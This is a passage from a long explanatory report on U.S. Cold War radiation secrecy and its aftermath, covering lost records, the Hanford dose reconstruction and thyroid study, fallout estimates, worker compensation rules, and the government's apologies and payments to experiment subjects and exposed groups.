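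The missing military records included much of the archive of the Navy's radiological defense laboratory and whole sections of the Army surgeon general's files. Army staff reported that they had destroyed all of the surgeon general's Top Secret records from the 1940s into the 1970s, except for one batch from 1949–50. At Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, which held chemical warfare records, staff said that years earlier they or their predecessors had declassified the Top Secret documents they could and destroyed the rest. Outside reviewers therefore could not see the papers that officials had considered too sensitive to release.

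Other gaps came from the limits of the inquiry. The committee's staff did not have time to read most of the AEC commissioners' files. They also could not get permission from the Energy Department's lawyers to examine a small collection of contract files from 1946 to 1965. Later reviewers may still be able to read these files.

### Proposals to prevent further losses

The Advisory Committee concluded that the government had not routinely created the records needed to account for secret programs or adequately kept those it did create. It recommended moving the most important collections to the National Archives and publishing the indexes and folder lists that agencies already had, after declassifying them where necessary. It also wanted agencies to keep complete public records of what they destroyed.

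The Clinton administration accepted much of this but not the last proposal. *Openness in Government*, part of its 1997 response, argued that keeping every destruction notice would be impractical because agencies routinely destroy so many records. Instead, the president was directing agencies to keep records of classified human experiments permanently.

The objection seems weak. The Department of Energy's 6.75 billion pages filled 3.2 million cubic feet, or roughly 2,100 pages per cubic foot, so a one-page notice for each cubic foot destroyed would take up about 0.05 percent of the space the records had. The president's alternative was also narrow, since most of the experiments the committee found had never been classified, and it did not cover records of accidents or releases.

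The Department of Energy had already adopted a broader rule for its own files in 1990, when it ordered its offices and contractors to stop destroying records that might be useful for studies of workers' or neighbors' health, even if a retention schedule allowed it. This probably helped future health studies more than a list of destroyed files could have, because it preserved the records themselves. But the order came after the three purges of intelligence files, and it could protect only records that staff recognized as relevant to health. A clerk might well not have recognized the relevance of an intelligence file or a box of invoices.

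The committee had also asked for a review of the CIA's record keeping, and the National Archives and Records Administration published one in March 2000, *Records Management in the Central Intelligence Agency*. The inspectors found sound rules and a reasonable training program, but few of the CIA's thousands of electronic systems had approved schedules, which put valuable information at serious risk. Some employees also treated their own files as unofficial because they believed the same information was available elsewhere. The CIA had made a similar assumption in 1975 about where MKULTRA's papers would be.

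### Survival bias

Everything known about Cold War concealment comes from surviving records and people's memories. According to *State Secrecy, Archival Negligence, and the End of History*, the public can learn what its government did only if officials don't destroy records or classify them without cause, agencies keep them organized on stable media, and archivists recognize which ones matter and let people read them. If each record independently had a 90 percent chance of getting through each of five such steps, only about 59 percent of records would reach readers.

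This would matter less if the losses were random. The St. Louis fire was fairly close to random, because which files burned depended on where they were shelved. But Gottlieb and the staff at Edgewood destroyed files because of what was in them.

Uneven loss of records can make concealment look much rarer than it was. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials ran 1,000 programs and concealed a hazard in 200 of them. Records survive for a quarter of the programs with a concealed hazard and three-quarters of the others, or 50 and 600 programs. Someone who read all the surviving files would find concealment in about 8 percent of the programs they covered, when the true figure for all programs was 20 percent.

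But reporters and investigators choose what to read by following tips and looking for scandals. If they read all 50 of the files that reveal concealment and only one in ten of the others, they would find it in 50 of the 110 programs they read about, or 45 percent. The same history can therefore make concealment look much rarer or much more common than it was. The opened files prove that officials hid hazards, but they can't be used to work out how often this happened.

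To estimate how much is missing, reviewers need a list of programs compiled independently of the surviving files. MKULTRA has one. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general counted 144 subprojects on controlling human behavior, and the boxes found in 1977 covered 149. The two counts may not include exactly the same projects, but they are close enough to suggest that few subprojects are missing altogether. Reviewers can't run the same check on the AEC's Division of Intelligence, because staff destroyed both its files and the lists of what they had destroyed.

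## Estimating radiation doses decades later

Scientists had no thyroid measurements from the 1940s, so they had to estimate how much radiation children near Hanford had received by calculating forward from what the plant released. Estimating a past dose from surviving records and models is called dose reconstruction.

### From the smokestack to the thyroid

Iodine-131 reached people mainly through milk. The National Research Council's *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report*, an outside assessment of a health study at Hanford, describes how iodine settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, people drank the milk, and the iodine collected in their thyroids. Young children received the largest doses from a given amount of iodine because their thyroids are small.

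A simplified reconstruction multiplies one factor for each step:

*D* = *R* × *W* × *S* × *G* × *C* × *M* × *T*

The values below are invented to show how a release leads to a dose. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a milligray (mGy) is a unit of the energy that radiation deposits in tissue.

| Factor | Invented value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *R*, release | 1,000 curies | 37 trillion becquerels |
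| *W*, wind | 10% drifts over the district | 3.7 trillion becquerels |
| *S*, settling | one part in 100 million lands on each square meter | 37,000 becquerels per square meter |
| *G*, grazing | the cow eats the iodine from 100 square meters | 3.7 million becquerels |
| *C*, cow to milk | each liter contains 1% of the cow's daily intake | 37,000 becquerels per liter, added up over all the days |
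| *M*, milk | the child drinks half a liter a day | 18,500 becquerels swallowed |
| *T*, thyroid | 0.002 mGy per becquerel | 37 mGy |

Errors in the factors multiply too. If each of the seven values could be half or twice the true one, and all the errors went the same way, the dose would be wrong by a factor of 2^7, or 128. Independent errors partly cancel, however. Under the usual assumption that the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, the combined uncertainty is a factor of

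2^√7 ≈ 6.3,

so the child's dose could plausibly lie anywhere from about 6 to 230 mGy.

Opening more records may narrow this range less than hoped. If newly declassified logs showed the exact release but the other six factors stayed as uncertain, the combined uncertainty would fall only to a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5.

### The Hanford dose project

In 1987, a year after it made public the first 19,000 pages of Hanford's records, the Department of Energy ordered a study of the site's radioactive releases and the doses people nearby had received. It declassified thousands more documents for the study, which became the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction (HEDR) Project. Scientists at Battelle, a Hanford contractor, did the calculations. According to the National Academies' *Management of HEDR Activities*, a panel of independent scientists and members of the public directed their work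 from 1988, mainly to avoid a conflict of interest.

The release was one of the better documented steps. Some stack measurements and weather records were missing, but the National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* describes daily operating logs with no apparent gaps. The logs recorded when workers processed each batch of fuel, so scientists could calculate how much iodine it still contained.

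In the first years, workers processed fuel after only a few days of cooling because the government urgently wanted plutonium. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* gives this as the main reason most of the iodine escaped between 1944 and 1947. The plant later let fuel cool for about six months, which leaves less than one part in five million of the iodine-131.

The project put the total release at 740,000 curies, according to *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, a guide for residents from the federal health agency ATSDR. That is somewhat below the figure of nearly a million that emerged in 1986.

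Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Iodine-131 releases from the Hanford Site, 1944--1947* describes 100 alternative versions of the hourly releases. A computer generated them by repeatedly drawing random values for the uncertain quantities, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The National Academies' *Atmospheric Pathways* explains that the project then estimated doses for 12 types of people at 1,102 locations across 75,000 square miles.

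Later steps in the chain depended much more on models, since few measurements from the 1940s existed. The National Research Council judged that the project's own checks supported the dose estimates to within a factor of two or three. It noted that the project had used a figure for the transfer of iodine from a cow's feed to its milk that was about twice as high as in other studies. Other scientists argued that the project had underestimated the release, but the council calculated that correcting for this would raise the total by only about 30 percent. If both criticisms are right, the true doses were on average about a third lower than the estimates.

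### The thyroid study and its null result

In 1988 Congress ordered a study of whether Hanford's iodine had caused thyroid disease. Davis, Kopecky and colleagues (2002), in *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report*, describe how they carried it out for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

1. They used birth records to select 5,199 people born from 1940 to 1946 to mothers in seven Washington counties, some heavily exposed and others much less so.
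2. They traced nearly 94 percent of them, about 50 years later, and examined 3,447 at clinics.
3. Two doctors separately felt each person's thyroid, and staff took blood and made an ultrasound scan. The examiners did not know the participants' doses.
4. Interviewers telephoned participants' mothers or other relatives to ask where the family had lived and what milk the child had drunk. They sent booklets in advance to help people remember.
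5. A computer program from the dose project used the answers to calculate 100 possible doses for each person, and the researchers took the median.

The researchers had no interview with a relative for 38 percent of participants, so they used the participants' own limited information and standard assumptions about diet. They estimated doses for 3,191 people. The average was 174 mGy, but most people had received much less, and a few had received more than ten times the average.

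The researchers then tested whether disease became more common as the dose rose. Their main model was a straight line,

chance of disease = *a* + *bD*,

in which *a* is the chance without any Hanford dose, set separately for men and women, and *b* is the change in that chance for each gray (1,000 mGy). The table gives *b* as extra cases per 1,000 people per gray, with the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval.

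| Condition | Cases | Extra cases per 1,000 people per gray | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid cancer | 19 | 2 | 17 |
| Benign nodule | 249 | −8 | 41 |
| Underactive thyroid | 267 | −6 | 47 |
| Autoimmune thyroiditis | 625 | −26 | 44 |
| Any abnormality on ultrasound | 1,596 | 31 | 116 |

Neither these trends nor those for the other thyroid conditions were statistically significant. Using different definitions of disease and ways of estimating exposure did not change the result. The only significant finding was slightly lower blood calcium at higher doses. Davis and colleagues could not explain it, but average levels stayed well within the normal range.

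The study left out Native Americans, although Congress had asked for them to be included and nine tribes and nations had land in the region. Many of their members ate traditional foods and moved with the seasons, so the dose project's assumptions might not fit them. The researchers calculated that even with 6,426 tribal participants, a study would have only a 50 percent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, and they recommended against one. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the tribes.

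### What the Hanford study could detect

The draft the researchers released in January 1999 caused an outcry. Someone had leaked the findings to *The New York Times* before most of the local briefings. In the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study*, an advocate for people living downwind recalls taking CDC officials a protest letter signed by more than 22 representatives of citizens' groups. The letter objected to both the science and the way the researchers had presented it.

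The National Research Council agreed with much of this. It praised the medical work and the choice of participants but concluded that the draft had overstated the study's statistical power, "perhaps substantially." Power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size.

Part of the problem was the small number of cancers. The council calculated that, on the draft's own assumptions, about 34 participants should have had thyroid cancer, 19 of them without any radiation from Hanford and 15 because of it. Doctors found 20. This is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks, because the 19 was itself an assumption and the number of thyroid cancers doctors find depends heavily on how hard they look. Comparing people with high and low doses avoids this difficulty, but only 14 of the 20 people with cancer had dose estimates.

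The council was also concerned about errors in the doses. If a mother misremembers how much milk her child drank, the child may end up in the wrong part of the dose range. Such errors blur the difference between high and low doses and flatten the trend. In a simple case,

observed slope = true slope × *V* / (*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variance of the true doses and *E* the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, the study will see only half the true effect. A different kind of error arises when researchers give everyone in a group the group's average dose. Individuals' true doses scatter around that average, but the slope is not flattened on average. The draft's power calculations had treated all the errors as if they were of this milder kind. According to the National Academies, the dose project had probably also left out some uncertainties, such as how farmers fed their cows and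 where dairies sold their milk.

Thyroid disease tended to be more common in the counties with less fallout, perhaps for reasons unrelated to Hanford. This would have lowered the trend of disease with dose and could also have hidden an effect.

Davis and colleagues addressed many of these points in the final report. They repeated the analysis without the low-exposure counties, allowed for errors in the doses, and used simulations to estimate how much statistical power the study had lost. They judged the loss modest, and the results did not change. They could not rule out an effect, but thought any effect was probably too small to detect with the best available methods. The work appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in December 2004 (Health Physics Society, 2004).

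At the upper limit for thyroid cancer, 17 extra cases per 1,000 people per gray, the 3,191 people studied would have had about nine extra cancers, given their average dose of 0.174 gray. The study is therefore compatible with anything from none to about nine extra cancers, but not with the 15 that the draft's assumptions implied. The real upper limit is probably somewhat higher, because this interval treats the doses as exact. The critics were right that the draft claimed too much certainty, but the evidence still counts against a large effect. It cannot show whether Hanford caused any particular person's illness.

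### Two estimates of nationwide fallout

A 1983 law required the health department to estimate how much iodine-131 Americans had received from nuclear tests in Nevada, and the department gave the task to the National Cancer Institute. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999) reviews the result. The cancer institute's scientists soon realized that they could not calculate each person's dose, so they estimated doses for typical people of different ages in every county of the 48 contiguous states after each test. They worked largely from old measurements of fallout on sheets of sticky film that the government had put out in nearly every state.

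The average thyroid dose was about 20 mGy among some 160 million people. A separate calculation estimated 11,300 to 212,000 resulting thyroid cancers, with a central estimate of 49,000. The range is wide partly because nobody knew how dangerous iodine-131 was at such doses. In *NCI Management of Radiation Studies*, Klausner (1998), the institute's director, explained that his staff had started from the known risk of external radiation and assumed how the risk from iodine compared with it. He added that the outside reviewers thought the true number was probably in the lower part of the range.

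The Hanford study provides a rough check. An average of 0.02 gray among 160 million people, with 49,000 cancers, implies about 15 cancers per 1,000 people per gray, just inside Hanford's upper limit of 17. The Hanford participants were exposed as small children, when the thyroid is most sensitive, so their risk should be higher than the whole population's. But they were only about 50 when doctors examined them, and the national figure covers a lifetime. The comparison also mildly favors the lower part of the range.

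The institute published its study in October 1997, but the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1998) described it as essentially complete as early as 1990. Snyder's *No Excuses For Late Radiation Data* dates most of the work to 1992. These dates put the delay at five to seven years. The Democratic minority on the committee's investigations subcommittee blamed mismanagement for the delay, and critics did not blame classification. A draft Senate report concluded that the institute had "virtually shelved" the study, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Fallout Study Mishandled, Says Report*.

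Klausner told senators in 1997 that the institute should have warned people in high-risk areas in 1992. A year later he said the delay had not harmed public health. An official at HHS, the institute's parent department, conceded that the work had taken too long. Klausner's claim that the delay did no harm is plausible, because the iodine had decayed decades earlier and no report could have reduced anyone's dose. But people who had drunk a lot of farm milk as children lost several years in which they could have discussed their exposure with a doctor.

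A warning in the 1950s would have been far more useful than a dose estimate decades later. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60* (1998), Senator Tom Harkin said the government did warn the photographic industry. By his account, radioactive snow fell on Kodak's plant in Rochester, New York, after the first Nevada test, and the company complained that fallout could fog its film. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to tell Kodak where future fallout was likely to land, and the government gave the whole industry maps and forecasts. Harkin, who had grown up drinking local milk in one of Iowa's fallout hot spots, asked why dairy farmers had received none.

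The same forecasts could have helped farmers keep cows off contaminated grass, or dairies store milk until the iodine decayed. According to *Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997), children received 15 to 70 times as much radiation as officials had reported to Congress.

CDC and the National Cancer Institute later made a broader estimate that included other countries' tests and more kinds of cancer. Their draft attributed about 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States to fallout. The draft became public in March 2002 but had not been formally published by February 2003, when the Los Angeles Times' *Report Links Nuclear Tests, Cancer* reported on a review by the National Research Council. The reviewers wanted the agencies to update the iodine figures with new evidence from the Chernobyl accident but urged them not to delay publication to do so.

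Americans born in 1951 were exposed to fallout at the most vulnerable age. The draft also estimated that fallout would cause about 1,000 extra cancer deaths among these 3.8 million people, compared with about 250,000 from smoking.

### What opened files changed in French Polynesia

France exploded 41 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over its Pacific territory between 1966 and 1974. In 2006 the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, published estimates of the islanders' doses, but outsiders could not check them properly without the original measurements. France declassified many of the files in 2013, after veterans' groups went to court.

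Sébastien Philippe, Sonya Schoenberger and Nabil Ahmed used these files to recalculate the doses, and published their results in 2022. They found that the CEA could have underestimated some doses by a factor of two to ten. One reason was that it had not counted contaminated rainwater that some islanders drank. They also modeled the cloud from a test in July 1974, called Centaure, which passed over Tahiti. They concluded that about 110,000 people, most of the territory's population, could have received more than one millisievert in a year. (A millisievert measures dose with an allowance for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches.)

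Dose estimates matter because France can refuse compensation to people whose yearly dose stayed below one millisievert. The CEA defended its method, which international experts had reviewed, and published its own account of the tests. Uncertainty in the estimates undermines the threshold even if neither side is clearly right. If the best estimate for a Tahitian is 0.7 millisieverts and the uncertainty is a factor of two, the true dose could easily be above or below the threshold. In June 2025 an inquiry by France's National Assembly recommended abolishing the threshold.

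### Probability of causation

The United States uses a different test for nuclear weapons workers with cancer. It does not ask whether a worker's dose exceeded a fixed limit, but how likely it is that radiation at work caused the disease. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) reconstructs the worker's dose, and the Labor Department uses it to calculate the probability of causation:

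probability of causation = ERR / (1 + ERR).

Excess relative risk (ERR) is the increase in risk from radiation divided by the risk without it. If a dose raises the risk of a cancer by 20 percent, the ERR is 0.2. For every 100 cases that would have occurred anyway, radiation adds 20, so it accounts for 20 of 120 cases, or about 17 percent.

The calculation produces a range of uncertainty around the best estimate, and the government pays if the upper 99 percent limit is at least 50 percent, which happens when the upper limit for ERR is at least 1. This worker could therefore be paid even though the best estimate is below 50 percent.

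Three hypothetical workers have the same best estimate, an ERR of 0.2, but their records differ in quality. If the logarithm of ERR follows a bell curve, the upper limit for each worker is 0.2 × *g*^2.33, where *g* is the uncertainty expressed as a factor.

| Uncertainty factor *g* | Upper limit for ERR | Upper limit for probability of causation | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 34% | No |
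| 2 | 1.00 | 50% | Yes, just |
| 3 | 2.58 | 72% | Yes |

The compensation rule resolves uncertainty about a dose in the worker's favor, so a worker with good records can be worse off than one with poor records. This is fair because the government and its contractors were responsible for measuring the doses and keeping the records. An accepted consequence is that many people will receive money for cancers that radiation did not cause. Better records can still help a worker if they show that the dose was higher than anyone had assumed.

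The test depends on an accurate estimate of how much risk each unit of dose adds. Wing, Richardson and Stewart (1999), in *The Relevance of Occupational Epidemiology to Radiation Protection Standards*, criticize the main source of such estimates, the long-term study of Japan's atomic bomb survivors. Researchers drew up its list of participants only after a census in 1950, so everyone on it had lived through five hard years after the bombings. They may have been unusually robust, which would make radiation look safer than it is. Estimates of their doses also relied on models of the bombs and on survivors' memories of where they had been. Many nuclear workers, by contrast, had worn badges that measured their individual exposure.

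Worker studies also have weaknesses, as Wing and colleagues acknowledge. Workers sometimes left off their badges, some readings are missing, and people healthy enough to hold such jobs tend to get less cancer than the general population. The bomb survivors received a much wider range of doses, which makes an effect easier to see. But if the critics are right, the whole range of estimates may be too low, so even a generous upper limit gives workers only limited protection.

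### Workers whose doses cannot be estimated

Sometimes the records are too poor to support even a wide range of dose estimates. NIOSH may then recommend adding everyone who worked at a site in a certain period to the Special Exposure Cohort. Before adding them, the government must find that it cannot estimate the group's doses accurately enough and that the radiation may well have endangered their health. Members who develop certain listed cancers do not have to show any probability of causation, but they must usually have worked at the site for at least 250 days.

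One route into the cohort begins when NIOSH cannot reconstruct a single worker's dose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *How will NIOSH evaluate a petition by a claimant whose dose reconstruction*, NIOSH can define a class from the research it has already done on that worker, so that it can settle the claim quickly. It can then study whether to add a second class of similar co-workers.

EECAP, a group that helps sick workers with claims, lists two accepted classes for Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose scientists had estimated the consequences of reactor accidents for the Atomic Energy Commission. One class covers January 1947 through December 1979, and the other covers January 1980 through December 1993. Staff had destroyed some of Brookhaven's older files under routine schedules, but those may not have been the records NIOSH needed. The second class is more surprising because,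 long after the early rush to build bombs, a national laboratory could have been expected to keep usable exposure records.

When a whole class of workers is accepted, they don't have to prove what their employer failed to record, but the outcome depends on when they were employed. A Brookhaven employee who started in 1994 and developed the same cancer as an older colleague would need a reconstructed dose and a high enough probability of causation. Acceptance also doesn't establish how much radiation anyone received, so it adds little to what scientists know about the risk.

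### The K-25 request

The K-25 uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge had unusually good exposure records, but some were secret. More than 65 workers had developed multiple myeloma, a usually fatal cancer of the blood-forming organs, which seemed like a lot for the size of the workforce. Scientists wanted to compare the workers' exposures, and in October 1995 NIOSH (1995) wrote to the plant's managers asking them to declassify all the exposure data.

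*A Critical Review of the Department of Energy's Epidemiologic Research* describes how the department and its predecessors generally refused to share such data with scientists whom neither they nor their contractors employed. When the first adequate study of the workers, begun in the mid-1960s, suggested that they had more cancers than expected, officials disputed the findings and denied the researchers further access to the data. In 1990 the Energy Department agreed to transfer such research to the health department but continued to pay for it.

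The agreement gave researchers with security clearances access to the plants, so NIOSH could probably have read the K-25 data without having them declassified. But its policy was to avoid classified information because other scientists could not check the results. Earlier studies based on secret data had drawn much criticism for that reason. Plant officials had identified four sets of data as Restricted Data, and some of these sets concerned known or suspected causes of myeloma.

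NIOSH proposed a compromise in which the department would use codes for the names of secret compounds and processes it could not declassify. Researchers could then test whether workers exposed to "compound A" had more myeloma, and outsiders could check the statistics. But if the researchers found a link, workers at other plants would not know which compound to avoid until someone declassified its name.

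## From findings to apologies, payments and new rules

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments usually did not know who had been exposed or at what dose, so it could not base remedies on estimates of how radiation had affected each person. Its October 1995 recommendations depended more on whether the government had hidden an experiment, injured someone or failed to ask for consent.

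### The apology

Ruth Faden, the committee's chair, gave President Clinton its report at a ceremony on October 3, 1995. There, Clinton offered "a sincere apology" to the subjects, their families and their communities, and said the government had failed in its duty to tell the truth. This was about 50 years after the plutonium injections and 21 years after the end of the period the committee studied.

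The committee had asked for individual apologies to three groups: people from whom officials had withheld information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, people injured by certain experiments, and people who were not injured but whom researchers had used without proper consent or selected unfairly. Three of the 14 members did not support apologies to the uninjured group. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reports that they feared narrow criteria would leave many people resentful, while broad ones would make an apology meaningless. The majority replied that people who clearly deserved an apology should not be denied one because evidence was missing in similar cases. All the members agreed that the children used in experiments at the Fernald State School in Massachusetts deserved an apology.

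The administration responded formally in March 1997 with the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*. The administration judged that Clinton's apology was enough for most subjects, because individual apologies would have required investigating each case. The general apology saved a great deal of work but means little to people who do not know they were subjects.

Most subjects probably never found out. The committee recommended notifying people for health reasons only if an experiment had raised their risk of fatal cancer by at least one in 1,000 and by more than 10 percent for the organ concerned, and if early treatment would do more good than harm. It admitted that the risk level was arbitrary and found nobody who met the criteria in the experiments it reviewed for this purpose. The administration agreed to notify some others too, including anyone who asked and anyone likely to qualify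 for compensation.

By December 1996, federal agencies had answered nearly 29,000 inquiries, many presumably from people who had never been subjects. At a workshop in February 1996, some participants wanted the government to notify everyone it had wronged and pay for them to see doctors of their choice, but for most experiments nobody had the subjects' names.

### Payments to subjects of experiments

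The committee recommended paying people or their families, even without proof of injury, if officials had kept an experiment secret to avoid embarrassment or liability and so denied them the chance to seek redress. It found only three such cases: the 18 plutonium patients, a patient known as Cal-Z who had received zirconium, and several people who had received whole-body radiation from doctors during the Second World War. The government counted 52 people in the zirconium and wartime radiation cases but could not identify any of them.

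The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments also wanted payments for physical injuries from experiments that offered no medical benefit, or in which doctors had presented a controversial treatment as standard. It named several candidates, including the prisoners whose testicles researchers had x-rayed, the patients injected with uranium, and some children who had received radioactive iodine. The committee had no time to examine each person's medical records, so it left the courts or another panel to decide who had been injured.

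In November 1996, Energy Secretary O'Leary announced a settlement of $4.8 million for 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium, or $400,000 each, according to an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1996). Eleven of the 12 had died, so their families received the money; the only survivor was a woman in upstate New York. By March 1997, the government had settled with the families of 16 of the 18 plutonium patients, which were all the families that had come forward. Those 16 patients made up only 23 percent of the 70 people in the committee's three cases.

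At the time, someone who had developed cancer after living downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests could get $50,000 from the government. The family of each patient injected with plutonium received eight times as much, though nobody had shown that the plutonium had injured any of the patients. The larger sum is easier to justify as compensation for deliberate deception than for illness.

Declassification made much of this possible for the injection families. To qualify without proof of injury, they needed evidence of why officials had kept the experiments secret. The documents containing that evidence were secret until the committee retrieved them in 1994. Without them, the committee could still have condemned the injections, but it would have lacked its main argument for paying every family.

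Other subjects sued. In the 1940s, researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee gave pregnant women radioactive iron without their consent. More than 800 women and their children settled for $10.3 million in 1998, according to *Vanderbilt University Radiation Exposure Class Action Lawsuit*, an account by their law firm, Lieff Cabraser. That is less than $13,000 each before legal fees. The firm credits O'Leary's 1993 disclosures with revealing the facts.

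Prisoners in Washington State settled for $2.4 million, according to Prison Legal News' *Washington Radiation Suit Settled for $2.4 Million* (2000). In a separate case brought by Oregon prisoners, all the defendants except the United States agreed to mediation in August 2000. The mediation led to a proposed settlement for 67 men, Prison Legal News reports.

### Why it was hard to sue the government

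People can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 permits suits over the negligence of federal employees, but not over policy choices that the law leaves to officials' judgment. In the 1980s, appeals courts used this exception to reject claims by Navajo uranium miners and by people with cancer who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests, ten of whom had won at trial. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 1950 that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government over injuries connected with their service.

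Claimants under the act must also file within two years, usually counted from when they learn of an injury and its cause. Concealment can delay the start, but the government may argue that a claimant should have found out sooner. News of the plutonium injections first appeared in 1976, so the government might have argued that a family filing in 1994 was 16 years late. A case was even harder if the patient had died, because the patient could no longer testify about what doctors had said and the relatives' right to sue depended on state law.

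The administration spared the injection families these disputes by settling their claims, using mediation where appropriate. The families could have waited much longer if the government had chosen to defend itself in court.

### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

For much larger groups, Congress had created an alternative to lawsuits in 1990. Under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA), people qualify by showing that they have a listed disease and lived or worked in a particular place during a particular period. They do not have to prove that radiation made them ill. The original payments were $50,000 for people who lived downwind of the Nevada tests, $75,000 for participants in atmospheric tests, and $100,000 for uranium miners.

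The miners also had to prove how much radon they had been exposed to. The threshold for nonsmokers was 200 working level months, a measure that combines the concentration of radon's decay products in the air with the length of exposure. For smokers, it was 300 to 500, depending on age. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments pointed out that most mines had no exposure measurements for 90 percent of the years they operated. It also objected that miners faced stricter rules than the other two groups, although their risks were far higher.

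The committee proposed paying any miner with lung cancer who had worked underground for some minimum time, such as a year. Radon appeared to have caused more than half of the lung cancer deaths among miners who had worked underground for at least a month. If so, paying every such miner with lung cancer would mean fewer than two payments for each cancer radon had caused. Congress lowered the threshold to 40 working level months in 2000. In 2002, it agreed to accept a year of mining instead, seven years after the committee recommended such a rule.

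The act lapsed in June 2024, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Sen. Hawley praises online portal for RECA claims* (2026), and the government accepted no new claims for more than a year. Congress revived and expanded it on July 4, 2025, in a large budget law. The Justice Department's web page *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014, since updated) lists all of Idaho, New Mexico and Utah as affected areas, along with parts of Arizona and Nevada. People in New Mexico who lived near the first nuclear test, in July 1945, could not claim as downwinders until the 2025 law, about 80 years later.

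The table shows the main conditions and the claims reported in the Justice Department's *AWARDS TO DATE 04/20/2026* (2026). Claims in all four groups also require a diagnosis of a listed disease.

| Group | Main condition | Payment | Approved | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | Usually a year in an affected area during the testing period | $100,000 | 1,433 | 9,088 |
| Test participants | Presence at an atmospheric test | $100,000 | 22 | 76 |
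| Uranium workers | Certain jobs between 1942 and 1990 | $100,000 | 123 | 666 |
| People near Manhattan Project waste | Having lived, worked or gone to school in a listed area | $50,000, or $25,000 for survivors | 1,854 | 12,628 |

The department had denied only one new claim by then, perhaps because it decided the simplest ones first. Under the old law, it had approved 27,311 downwinder claims, about 84 percent of those it decided, and paid a total of $1.37 billion. Awards for Manhattan Project waste totaled $87,975,000. If every award was either $50,000 to a living patient or $25,000 to the survivors of someone who had died, 1,665 went to patients and 189 to survivors.

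By November 17, 2026, the Justice Department had received more than 67,000 claims under the renewed act and approved over 14,000 of them, worth more than $1 billion (Justice Department, 2026). Four weeks earlier, WBAP had published *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026). The increase from $859 million implies about 500 approvals a week. At that rate, the department would need roughly two more years to deal with the claims already filed. The fund is due to close soon after that, on December 31, 2028, according to *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*, a clinic's guide for patients. People can file new claims until the end of 2027.

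### The energy workers' program

In October 2000 Congress created a separate program for people who had made nuclear weapons, including employees of the Department of Energy's contractors and of private factories that processed nuclear materials. It pays $150,000 and medical costs to workers with radiation-related cancer or with lung disease caused by beryllium, a toxic metal used in weapons. Most workers with cancer have to pass the probability of causation test unless they belong to the Special Exposure Cohort. In 2004 Congress added payments of up to $250,000 for disability and lost wages caused by toxic substances at the department's sites. By the early 2020s the program had paid out more than $20 billion, including medical bills, much more than RECA.

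Old documents helped make the case for the program. A month before Congress acted, the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), a group critical of weapons production, published dose estimates for three private factories of the 1940s and 1950s. *USA Today* had commissioned the estimates, which IEER based on official records. According to IEER's *U.S. Government Failed to Protect Early Nuclear Weapons Workers From Radiation Risks* (2000), the highest dose gave a worker a 40 percent chance of dying of cancer because of radiation, which tripled the ordinary risk. If a worker with that dose died of cancer, the probability that radiation caused it would be two-thirds.

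The records also showed what officials had told the workers. A manager at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote that contamination in the air at one factory was sometimes hundreds of times the tolerable level. In the same letter, he reported that one of his staff had told workers there that the agency's records showed "no unusual hazard."

The study is unlikely to have prompted the legislation, since Congress finished it only weeks later. Sick workers had been pressing their claims for years, some in court. According to *DOE agrees to “Historic” settlement in Fernald case*, the Department of Energy had promised at least $20 million to former workers at its Fernald uranium plant in Ohio. The plant has no connection with the Fernald School.

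Even a law that favors workers does not guarantee payment. In 2018 Washington State told agencies to presume that work at Hanford had caused certain cancers and respiratory illnesses. *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* (Giordano and Block, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has since spent nearly $12 million opposing claims under this state law, which is separate from the federal program. Workers have filed 102 new claims since 2023, and the department has not recommended approving any of them. It has appealed one man's claim more than 20 times.

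### The fate of the 18 recommendations

The Advisory Committee made 18 recommendations, and the administration wrote in 1997 that it had adopted most of them. The table classifies the administration's answers. "Changed" includes recommendations it accepted only in part or left to others.

| No. | Committee's recommendation | Result | Government's response in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apologize to and pay subjects if secrecy had denied them redress | Accepted | Settled with 16 plutonium families; could not identify the other subjects |
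| 2 | Apologize to and pay people injured in certain experiments | Accepted | Would consider claims under existing law |
| 3 | Apologize individually to people wronged but not injured | Changed | Relied mainly on Clinton's general apology |
| 4 | Notify newly found subjects if medical care could help them | Accepted | Added other reasons for notifying people |
| 5 | Consider covering other exposed communities if evidence supported it | Accepted | Would wait for health studies |
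| 6 | Update the disease tables for veterans' claims | Accepted | Would hire scientists to do it |
| 7 | Pay miners with lung cancer without requiring a specific exposure | Changed | Proposed new exposure criteria, with time worked as an alternative |
| 8 | Continue medical care in the Marshall Islands and consider more atolls | Changed | Continued the care but added no atolls |
| 9 | Make ethics central to research on people | Accepted | Sponsored education programs |
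| 10 | Reform the ethics boards that approve research | Changed | Left most reforms to a new bioethics commission |
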